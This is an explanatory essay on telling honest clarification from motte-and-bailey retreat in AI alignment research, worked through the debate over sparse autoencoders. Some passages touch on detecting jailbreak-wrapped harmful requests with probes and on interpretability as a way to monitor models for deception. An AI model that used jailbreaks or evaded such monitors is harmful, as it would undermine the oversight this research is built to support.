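# Honest Clarification or Motte-and-Bailey Retreat: How to Judge Narrowed Claims in AI Alignment Research

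## What a motte-and-bailey is, and the kinds of narrowed claim

In a motte-and-bailey, someone asserts an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when critics challenge it, and returns to the ambitious claim once the critics have gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term for a habit he saw in academic philosophy, and people now use it in disputes of many kinds. These include disputes in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. When a proposed alignment method fails in other researchers' tests, its defenders often reply that they had claimed less than the critics suppose.

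A 2025 case shows how hard it can be to tell an old view from a new excuse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who study the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, reported that sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into separate concepts, did worse than a much simpler technique at recognising harmful requests. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, who does similar research at Anthropic, readily granted that they amounted to "fancy clustering" with a loose tie to the model's own mechanisms: "that's how I was treating them!" A reader could not tell from that remark alone whether Marks had held this view before. Marks also cited an earlier post and private messages, which do support the claim. But they are evidence only of what Marks thought, and Marks conceded in the same comment that many other people had hoped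 for far more.

### Shackel's castle

Nicholas Shackel took the image of the motte and bailey from medieval fortification in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The bailey is good land surrounded by a ditch that stops only light attacks. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but unpleasant to live in, and built only to keep the land. Under serious attack, the defenders withdraw to the tower until the attackers give up, then return to the land. In an argument, the bailey is the claim people want but cannot defend well, and the motte is a claim they can defend but don't much want.

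Shackel was criticizing postmodernist writers. Michel Foucault, for example, wrote that truth "is already power", and also that readers should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. The first remark is startling and, Shackel argues, false if "truth" has its ordinary meaning, but with Foucault's special meaning it is a mundane observation about institutions.

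A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of propositions, some easy to defend and some not, as Shackel explained in 2014 on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He was correcting the many readers who, because of examples like this one, thought of it as a trick with double meanings. The doctrine is neither a fallacy, which is an invalid argument, nor equivocation, which is a change in a word's meaning partway through an argument. People can build fallacies on it, most crudely by offering the arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. An ambiguous word is one of many ways to move between the two.

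The correction matters for alignment because the claims made for a method seldom depend on one ambiguous word. "This technique finds some of a model's concepts" and "this technique finds all of a model's concepts" use the same terms in the same senses, but the second is a much stronger claim. A critic therefore has to look at everything people have said for a method, which leaves open how far one person should answer for what another said.

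### Three steps, and why the last one counts

Scott Alexander's November 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, brought the term to a wider public. In one of his examples, some people say a "singularity" is certain because the word only means a time when technology has become too strange to imagine, which is hard to deny. The rest of the time, they use the word for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence, which needs much more evidence.

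For a research method, the bailey is the *wide claim*, the stronger claim that won the method its interest. The motte is the *narrow claim*, the weaker one that remains after criticism. What sets things moving is usually a *negative result*, a finding that the method does not do what people claimed or expected of it. The pattern then runs as follows:

1. The defender asserts the wide claim.
2. Under criticism, the defender argues for the narrow claim, often adding that nobody ever meant more.
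3. The defender returns to the wide claim.

Steps 1 and 2 also describe a scientist who is wrong in public and learns from it. Suppose a team says that a drug cures a disease, a trial finds that it only eases one symptom, and the team from then on says that it eases the symptom. The team has retreated, as it should. Its modest claim would be shown to be cover for the bold one only if the team went back to saying that the drug cures the disease.

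The return to the wide claim can also coincide with the retreat, as when a team defends the narrow claim on a research forum while still making the wide one on its fundraising page. But if the wide claim doesn't still appear elsewhere, a critic who alleges a motte-and-bailey on the day of the retreat is predicting that the defender will return to it.

Critics commit what Alexander calls the weak man fallacy when they attack a real but unrepresentative and foolish proponent as though that person spoke for everyone. For example, a critic might take the most extreme enthusiast's version of a method and treat a sober researcher's reply as a retreat from it. Alexander expected one side to allege a motte-and-bailey and the other to allege a weak man, and he blamed the habit of debating vague collections of ideas instead of specific propositions.

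### Four outcomes

*Narrowing* here means any move from the wide claim to the narrow one after a negative result, whatever the motive. It takes one of four forms. In an *honest clarification*, the defender restates what a fair reader would already have understood from the original text. In an *acknowledged correction*, the authors say openly that their earlier claim was too strong. In an *unacknowledged narrowing*, the authors change the claim but present it as unchanged, and there is no evidence so far that the wide claim will return. In a *motte-and-bailey retreat*, the defender argues for the narrow claim but keeps using the wide one, or later resumes it.

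Suppose a team builds a lie detector for language models, and outsiders find that it misses lies told in a sales pitch.

| Outcome | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clarification | "The detector catches false answers to trivia questions. We have not tried it on other lies." | "As our paper said, it is for trivia questions." |
| Acknowledged correction | "The detector catches lies." | "We said it catches lies. That was too strong: it catches false trivia answers." |
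| Unacknowledged narrowing | "The detector catches lies." | "It is a detector for trivia questions, and it still works on those." |
| Motte-and-bailey retreat | "The detector catches lies." | "It is for trivia questions," to the critics; "The detector catches lies," in next year's funding proposal. |

The replies given in an honest clarification and an unacknowledged narrowing can be almost identical. The difference is in what was written before the test. An unacknowledged narrowing becomes a motte-and-bailey retreat only through something the team says elsewhere or later. So nobody can classify a case from the defence alone, however shifty or sincere it sounds.

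These labels also don't measure how useful the method is. A team that corrects itself with complete candour may be left with a detector for trivia answers that no one needs, and a method may be useful even if its team behaved badly. People who are angry about a dishonest narrowing tend to decide too quickly whether the remaining work deserves money and attention.

### Why narrowing is normal, and harder to judge in alignment

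Early claims for a method rest on few experiments, and later experiments show its limits. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a 2025 forum post on a follow-up to its authors' earlier work on sparse autoencoders, opens with the statement that the results "are now substantially more negative". Its authors write that they had badly wanted the technique to win. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described a similar change in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the study of models' inner mechanisms had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". These are acknowledged corrections, and researchers would make fewer of them if the field punished them.

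Sometimes people narrow a claim to keep the part they can still defend. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that sparse autoencoders perform worse than simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. They argue that sparse autoencoders are still powerful for discovering concepts nobody had specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. They openly present this as a response to the negative results, so they are not disguising a retreat, although the larger hopes they give up were mostly held by other people.

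Such cases are harder to judge in alignment, partly because its claims often concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Researchers test a method on today's models but value it for what it might do with far more capable ones. If it fails on today's models, a defender can say that it was always meant for future ones, and may well be right. Publishing norms allow papers to state such hopes. The checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires claims to match results but permits "aspirational goals as motivation" as long as it is clear that the paper does not attain them (reproduced in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). A paper can therefore properly state a hope in its introduction, and readers may still remember it as a finding.

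Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders are ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should let people do something new now. That is a sensible working rule, but it can't rule out a technique that becomes useful later. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they accept that some future form of the technique might prove useful even if the current form does not. They ask only that researchers keep that belief separate from the belief that current versions are great.

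The other difficulty is that alignment researchers make their claims in many places. Nanda's change of mind appears in a podcast, in blog posts and in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors", but Anthropic asks readers in the preface to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Readers should presumably hold the company to that sentence less firmly than to a paper's abstract, but it would be odd to ignore it.

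In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Stephen Casper (2024) accused Anthropic of "Motte and Bailey claims". His complaint covered sweeping sentences from a paper, promotional posts by the company and its staff, and a *New York Times* article. Commenters replied with admissions of difficulty from the same paper and article, and both sides' quotations were genuine.

### The technical terms behind the main case

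The best-documented argument about narrowed claims in alignment is about sparse autoencoders, and following it requires knowing how language models store concepts. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Using combinations lets a model store many more concepts than it has neurons, but also makes the model hard to interpret.

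A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of "features" $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the few that are active. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. The second penalizes feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs had 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

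The network learns features without being given a list of concepts to find, and researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. Early features responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers. Researchers hoped these features would be the model's own concepts. In the exchange that Marks copied to the forum, Nanda said people had initially wanted to find things nobody knew to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break the activations down completely. Nanda called discovering unknown things, on its own, "a weaker claim".

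A *linear probe* is much simpler. The researcher picks a property in advance, such as harmful intent, and collects examples with and without it. A classifier then learns one weight for each number in the activations, adds up the weighted numbers, and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold. A probe can also take SAE features as its input. Peng and colleagues point out that these features contain less information than the original activations, so a probe that uses them needs some other advantage to make up for the loss.

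Researchers test a method by comparing it with a *baseline*, a simpler or existing method. A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports an experiment in which probes on SAE features beat the baselines in 2.2% of cases when the probes read only the last token, and in 19.6% when they pooled information from the whole text. However, the baselines were still reading only the last token. When the baselines also used the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

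Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with an even harsher baseline, SAEs with key parts frozen at, or held close to, random values. The baseline SAEs got 0.87 on a standard score for how interpretable the features are, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This conclusion is about the scores, so SAEs may still have learned something the scores don't measure. But in a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs rebuilt the data fairly well while recovering only 7–9% of those features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

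An *out-of-distribution test* checks a method on data that differ in kind from its training data. A probe may succeed in training by relying on an accidental pattern, such as punctuation common in the harmful examples, and then fail when that pattern is missing. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs might have their advantage here, since a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with some requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked dangerous.

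Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Probes on about twenty features fitted them and handled new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team find stray formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training sets. The team removed these differences, which might have misled the linear probes, before making the comparison.

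## Recording the original claim: texts, dates and speakers

An honest clarification and an unacknowledged narrowing can use the same words, so a critic has to find out what the team wrote before the unfavorable test result. A *claim record* is a dated list of what people claimed for a method, in which text, and for which readers. The best time to build one is before forming a view of anyone's conduct, because people who start out accusing or defending a team tend to stop looking once they find a sentence that supports their side.

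Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is a good worked example. It describes training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model already in public use. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the technique would work on a commercial one. After later tests of SAEs went badly, people began to argue about what Anthropic had promised.

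### Collecting the texts

The record should include every version of the paper, along with the announcement, companion posts, talks, and any fundraising or recruiting material. Papers often point to these other texts. In their acknowledgments, Templeton and colleagues thank Anthropic's communications team for supporting the public side of the work and its policy team for helping with a two-page policy brief. Anthropic's announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, also links to a policy memo, which a critic can read to find out what policymakers were told. The paper's 2024 web page also carries a hiring notice. Hiring notices belong in the record if they contain claims about the method, because their readers are deciding where to spend their careers. This one mentions only that the team has 18 people and is growing fast.

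The record of a companion post should state its genre. Anthropic published informal research updates in April and July 2024, both with the same lab-meeting preface as the 2026 one. The April update still belongs in the record because Templeton and colleagues refer readers to it for details of how they trained the SAEs. Talks are best cited from the recording, with the minute noted, since slides rarely include the spoken qualifications.

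The record should also include news reports, with the journalist listed as the speaker. On the day of release, VentureBeat, in *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, quoted the researchers as writing "in a new paper" that this was the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. That sentence is from Anthropic's announcement, not the paper. A reader who trusted the quotation would hold the paper's 26 authors to a claim from the company's publicity.

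### What to write down for each claim

Each entry should record the claim's date, speaker, audience, scope, strength and place in the text. It should also quote the claim word for word, along with the surrounding sentences, because they often contain qualifications.

A critic can sometimes attribute a claim to specific authors rather than to the whole list. Templeton and colleagues, for example, report that Chris Olah wrote the introduction and the discussion, which includes the limitations, and that Olah and Jack Lindsey wrote the section on safety-relevant features. All the authors are responsible for the paper, but if one of them later says "I always thought so", a critic can check whether that person wrote the relevant passage.

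A claim's scope is the models, tasks and conditions it covers. In this case, that is one layer halfway through one version of one model, and SAEs trained on ordinary text with none of the chat-style data that Anthropic had used to finetune Claude. The predecessor, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), had a narrower scope still, since it studied a language model with only one layer. A sentence about "language models" in general goes beyond both experiments.

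The strength of a claim depends mostly on its verbs. Templeton and colleagues write that "one hope for interpretability" is that it can be a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that appear safe in training will also be safe in use. In the announcement released with the paper, Anthropic presented this hope as an ability, writing that its techniques "can provide" such a test set. Recording only that stronger sentence would be unfair, because earlier in the same paragraph Anthropic wrote that it "might be possible" to use the techniques to monitor AI systems for deception.

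Where a text states its limits matters because many people read only the beginning. Anthropic put them near the end of its announcement, after the entertaining experiments. It conceded there that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, that finding them all with current techniques would take far more computation than training the model took, and that it still had to show that the safety-relevant features could improve safety.

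### Dating a sentence

A document's date may not apply to every sentence in it. arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, lists each paper's versions with their dates. Readers can open the old versions and compare two of them with a text-comparison program. The earliest date is the day the paper was first posted there, but the text may be much older.

Most web pages have no public history, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many of them. Suppose the newest copy without a certain sentence is from day $a$, and the oldest copy with it is from a later day $b$. Then the sentence appeared on some day $t$ with

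$$a < t \le b$$

If the negative result came out before $a$ or after $b$, the order of events is clear. If it came out in between, the copies don't show which event came first. Forum posts often carry edit notes. These are good evidence that the author changed something, but they may not list every change.

If no old copy exists, other people's quotations can help date the wording. A sentence quoted in a dated post existed by that date, as long as nobody has edited the post since. References can show an earliest date, since a list that includes a 2025 publication can't have reached its present form before 2025.

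Some texts, such as Anthropic's information sheet for businesses, *Unlocking AI understanding*, have no date. The sheet describes "Golden Gate Claude" in the past tense. This was a 24-hour public demonstration of a model in which Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. On 3 June 2024, Aizi (2024) called the demonstration "recently-departed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, so the sheet is from late May 2024 at the earliest.

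Anthropic's page about its interpretability team is even harder to date. In a copy from June 2026, the company contrasts its "early work" on mapping models' internal mechanisms with its current focus on applying its methods to real models. The entry should read "on the page in June 2026", without a guess about when the company began describing its work that way.

The date to record for a recollection is the date someone wrote it down. Olah's July 2024 post on open problems begins with the answer Olah would have given a year earlier. The post is good evidence of Olah's view in July 2024, but weaker evidence of Olah's view in July 2023.

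### When a page has changed silently

Comparing copies of a text sometimes shows that someone added, softened or removed a sentence without saying so. A researcher who finds such a change should first save both copies and ask an archive to store the current page, since it may change again. The researcher can then enter the old and new wordings as separate claims, each with its own range of dates.

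Reviewers should judge a reply to critics against the wording that stood when the negative result came out. A caveat added later doesn't show that the team gave any warning, and a team that deletes a bold sentence has still published it. Reviewers should also ask the authors about silent edits, which can have ordinary causes such as a site redesign or a copy-editor's change. An archived copy may also lack text that the live page loaded separately. If no old copy or quotation survives, the record should list the date as unknown, and neither side should rely on the sentence.

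### The two versions of "Scaling Monosemanticity"

The paper first appeared as a web page dated 21 May 2024, with no abstract. In the opening summary, Templeton and colleagues report features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and caution readers "not to read too much into the mere existence" of such features. They point out that a model may know about lies without telling any. They later write that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

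That summary leaves out two other limits. The team had no ground truth, meaning no independent right answer against which to score a set of features. The training objective was also only a proxy for the team's goal of finding features that people can understand, and it was unclear how good a proxy it was.

The other limit is that the set of features was far from complete. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but in the largest SAE the team found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of that SAE's features were "dead", meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Both limits are in the limitations section, late in a very long paper, though the London example and a first admission about evaluation appear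 earlier.

The paper appeared on arXiv in May 2026, with May 21, 2024 still on its title page. This version has an abstract, and in its last sentence Templeton and colleagues concede that they have not found all the features and have no rigorous way to test whether the ones they found reflect what the model actually computes.

A careless reader who trusts the title page would wrongly conclude that the abstract contained both limits in 2024, and might blame the critics for not reading even the abstract. Another careless reader, who notices the posting date and knows how badly SAEs had done in the meantime, might make the opposite mistake and conclude that Anthropic invented the caveats afterwards and backdated them.

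Comparing the full texts rules out the first reading and counts heavily against the second. Apart from the abstract, the two versions are the same almost word for word, though the arXiv version numbers its references and lacks the hiring notice. Both contain the opening caution, the sentence about usefulness for safety and the limitations section. The file can't be from May 2024, because it cites a June 2024 paper from conference proceedings dated 2025. The old date has an innocent explanation, since it is the date of the web original and appears directly below the words "HTML version".

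Somebody could in principle have updated the web page to match the arXiv version, so today's page can't prove on its own what readers saw in 2024. Aizi's post helps show what they saw. It quotes the paper on the lack of "a gold-standard method of assessing the quality of a dictionary learning run" (dictionary learning is the family of techniques to which SAEs belong). A copy of the post from December 2025, months before the arXiv version existed, already has this quotation. Aizi also thought the paper gave "ample evidence" that current SAEs fail to find all the features, or even particular ones of interest. VentureBeat reported on release day that the research was very early and had identified only a fraction of the features. The evaluation problem was already known in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent some time looking for a satisfactory measure of success and had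 not found one.

The caveats therefore predate their appearance in the abstract. This evidence establishes when the admissions were made, but not when every word of the limitations section was written, so a dispute over an exact phrase would require an archived copy from 2024.

The abstract's wording is also a little broader than that of the old limitations section. In 2024 the stated worry was that the training objective might not capture interpretability. In the abstract, the team says it can't rigorously check whether the features are faithful to the model's computations, but in the 2024 announcement Anthropic had called them "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. Both statements can be true, since something can be likely without a rigorous test, but they give a reader different levels of confidence.

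The main entries of the record look like this:

| Date | Speaker and text | Audience | Scope | Claim and strength | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, web paper | Researchers | One-layer model | Admission: no satisfactory measure of success | Body |
| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, web paper | Researchers | Large models; tested on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | Flat assertion: SAEs "produce interpretable features" | Opening summary |
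| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, web paper | Researchers | Safety-relevant features | Warning: very preliminary, don't read too much into them | Opening summary |
| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, web paper | Researchers | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | Admission: no clear ground truth, features far from complete | Limitations |
| May 2024 | Anthropic, announcement | General public | "These techniques" | Flat assertion: they "can provide" a test set for safety | Late in the body |
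| May 2024 | Anthropic, announcement | General public | Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet | Admission: a small subset, usefulness for safety not yet shown | Near the end |
| Undated; late May 2024 or after | Anthropic, information sheet | Businesses | Interpretability techniques in general | Prediction: they "promise an audit trail" | Section on the future |
| May 2026 (title page: May 2024) | Templeton and colleagues, arXiv version | Researchers | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | Admission: features incomplete, no rigorous evaluation | Abstract |

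The entry for the information sheet shows why scope and place need their own columns. Anthropic told businesses that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" showing how a model arrived at a given answer. In the announcement, it had said that knowing a model's representations doesn't reveal how the model uses them. The audit trail line concerns interpretability as a whole, and it appears in a section where Anthropic first admits that the research is at an early stage. Quoted alone, the line looks like a wild claim about SAEs.

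### The literal text and the typical reader

Defenders of a method usually want critics to judge the literal text, while critics usually point to the impression it left. Anyone can check the literal text, and authors can't control what enthusiasts make of their work. But authors do choose their titles, labels and opening paragraphs, and they know that many readers will remember little else.

Aizi objected that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activations, which Aizi estimated by eye from the paper's graph to be under 10% of the total. Templeton and colleagues had disclosed that the feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens, and had argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Their text is accurate, but someone who remembers only the label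 will overestimate how selective the feature is. The record should therefore include both the label and the disclosure.

Evidence about the typical reader should come from real readers. Axios told general readers in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) that researchers had mapped portions of an AI's "mind", and it repeated the "first ever detailed look" line. VentureBeat reported the limits as well as the excitement, but it also put the number of features in today's largest models in the billions, although Templeton and colleagues write that they have no estimate. Anthropic is responsible for the "first ever" line, which it wrote for the public, but not for VentureBeat's figure.

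On the day the paper was released, Casper published a post comparing it with ten predictions he had made on 5 May 2024 about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and found that it fell short of what he had expected. Hindsight can't have shaped those predictions, so they are unusually good evidence of what a specialist reader hoped for, though not of what Anthropic promised.

A workable rule is to ask what a fair reader in the intended audience would have understood from the full text addressed to them. A researcher should read the limitations section before building on a paper. A customer or journalist can't be expected to look for it in a paper of more than sixty pages, so a caveat that appears only there doesn't qualify the announcement. By this rule, Anthropic warned both audiences in May 2024 that the features were incomplete and that nobody had yet shown them to be useful for safety, but it told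 only the researchers that it had no good way to evaluate the features.

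## Finding which claim the negative result refutes

When a team's method fails a test, the team sometimes replies, perhaps correctly, that the test didn't address what it had claimed. If the experiment didn't test the narrow claim, saying so isn't a retreat, because the team hasn't given anything up. A critic therefore needs to know which claim a negative result refutes before accusing anyone of abandoning it. The critic can find the possible claims in the claim record.

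Headlines are a poor guide to which claim a negative result refutes. A broad claim usually combines several narrower ones, and an experiment may provide strong evidence against one of them and almost none against another. In 2025, researchers published three large sets of negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neel Nanda and Sam Marks then publicly disagreed about what one of the tests had refuted, although neither disputed the numbers.

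### Splitting the wide claim

The procedure takes three steps:

1. Split the wide claim into parts, each of which could be true while the others are false.
2. For each part, write down what the experiment should show if the part is true, and what else has to be true for that prediction to follow.
3. Mark the predictions that failed.

It is best to do the first two steps before looking at the results. Once a prediction has failed, defenders will be tempted to decide that it never followed from the claim, and critics to decide that it obviously did.

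The extra assumptions in step 2 matter because they can take the blame. Suppose part $A$ leads to prediction $Q$ only with the help of an assumption $B$. Then

$$(A \land B) \Rightarrow Q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg Q \Rightarrow (\neg A \lor \neg B)$$

If $Q$ fails, at least one of $A$ and $B$ is false, but logic alone doesn't settle which. How far the failure counts against $A$ depends on how surprising it would be if $A$ were true. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio

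$$\frac{\Pr(\text{failure}\mid \text{not } A)}{\Pr(\text{failure}\mid A)}$$

If the method would probably have failed the test even with $A$ true, the ratio is close to 1 and the failure is weak evidence about $A$.

The wide claim for SAEs has at least four parts. Three come from Nanda's account of the early hopes: discovery, crispness and completeness. Discovery means that SAEs find things nobody knew to look for. Crispness means that a concept has its own feature, active exactly when the concept is present. Completeness means that the features together leave nothing out. The fourth is usefulness, which means that SAEs let people do some practical task better than they could with simpler tools.

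One claim about SAEs can be true while another is false. An SAE that misses most of a model's concepts might still find one that researchers didn't expect. Even if an SAE listed a model's concepts perfectly, it might be little help in spotting harmful requests if the model had no single concept of harm.

### Harmful requests

For their harmful-request test, Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. To make the task harder, they turned some harmful requests into innocent ones without removing the alarming words. In the training set, for instance, the user might ask only how many words a nasty text contained, while in the out-of-distribution set the user might ask the model to repeat the text in capitals. A classifier that reacted only to alarming words would get these wrong.

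They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The dense linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution.

The sparse SAE probes fell short of that on the unfamiliar data, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage. But after further training on chat data, the best single feature came close in some cases, and on familiar data, probes using as few as five features did nearly as well.

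The same post contains a second experiment that bears more directly on completeness. If $w$ stands for a linear probe's weights, $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's rebuilt version of the activations $x$, and $e$ for the error, then the probe's score is

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e$$

With a complete SAE, $e$ would be zero, and a probe trained on the rebuilt activations would do as well as one trained on the originals. On in-distribution test data, the two probes differed by only 0.0018. Out of distribution, the probe on rebuilt activations did worse by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs that had extra chat training. The SAEs had lost information that mattered for recognizing harmful intent.

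### 113 tasks and 500 concepts

A result on one task is weak evidence about a general tool. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, since nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the paper behind the "substantially more negative" forum post. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

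They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the usual tools. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then measured its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean, balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

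The researchers expected SAEs to do better where a dense probe has trouble learning. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For eight tasks they also changed the test data, for example by translating it into another language. SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of these conditions.

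A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after the team translated them into French. It was not active on the French phrase for "living room". The feature detects the English phrase rather than the idea, so its label is too broad. This isn't enough to show that the SAE went wrong, because the model itself may store the English phrase separately at that layer.

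In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested labels on a larger scale. They took 500 concept descriptions from the published labels of SAE features and had a language model write examples of each, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing. The test set included tricky cases that used a related word in a different sense. They ran the experiments at two layers in each of two Gemma models.

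| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means, about the simplest method possible, subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it. Steering means changing the model's activations (or, with prompting, its instructions) so that its answers include the concept. A language model scored each answer for the concept, relevance and fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

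The SAE usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but often it wasn't the one with the matching label, so a critic who quoted only the 0.695 would wrongly blame the features. When Wu and colleagues chose each feature using the training examples instead of the labels, about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method disappeared. They attribute part of the low score to the automatic labelling, which tends to favour individual words over abstract ideas. Simple word counts also scored 0.914, so the detection task can't have required much understanding.

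The steering result is harder to explain away, because choosing better features did not improve steering. But prompting steered best by a wide margin, and the linear probe did worse than the SAE, so the popular summary that SAEs lose to linear probes is false for steering.

All three studies used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs DeepMind released, so a defect in those SAEs would affect all three studies. But Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main results on a Llama model with a different set. None of the studies tested the SAEs Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, so a critic can use the results more confidently against a record entry about SAEs in general than against one about that model.

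### What Nanda and Marks disagreed about

In the exchange with Marks, Nanda wrote that discovery "remains promising" and that the DeepMind team had tested the other two hopes, crispness and completeness. Nanda argued that if an SAE had broken the activations down into clean concepts with nothing missing, a probe built on those concepts should have recognized harmful requests better than it did.

Marks disagreed, expecting that sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones even with a perfect SAE. Marks thought the experiment had tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false no matter how good the SAE is, and Marks thought the arguments for it had been fairly weak to begin with.

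Marks has the stronger argument about the sparse probes. Suppose an SAE is perfect and "harmful intent" is a blend of 200 small concepts. A probe restricted to twenty features has to ignore most of them, while a dense probe can use them all. Or suppose the perfect SAE has one feature for wanting to hurt someone and another for the style of a particular jailbreak. If both separate the training examples equally well, nothing in training favors the first. In either case the sparse probe fails even though crispness and completeness are both true, so the likelihood ratio may not be far above 1.

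Smith and colleagues concede most of this in their post. They list four possible explanations for the failure. Two are faults in the SAEs, which may have learned concepts messily or missed some altogether. The other two could hold even if the SAE were perfect. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few of the model's concepts, or accidental patterns may have features just as good as the real ones. The team guesses that several of these apply, and says it is more confused than before about whether even an ideal SAE should win. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly admit that even a model's true concepts might help a probe only mildly.

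The probe on rebuilt activations gives Nanda stronger evidence. It doesn't depend on sparsity, so Marks's objection, which was limited to sparse probes, doesn't apply. Researchers already knew that SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly, but the experiment showed that the lost part matters for a safety task, at least on unfamiliar data. The artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues also counts against completeness, because the three SAE designs that found under a tenth of the true features still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

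Nanda also replied that the size of the gap looks bad whatever the reason for it. Either harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or the SAEs are poor at finding it, and people who want to catch harmful requests are worse off in both cases. This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't support the claim to have tested crispness, because if the first explanation is right, the SAEs worked as they should.

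Marks argued that if a plain classifier beats an SAE at some task, then people need interpretability in general less than they thought, and the defeat shouldn't be blamed on SAEs alone. This may be true, but it gives little reason to use an SAE for that task.

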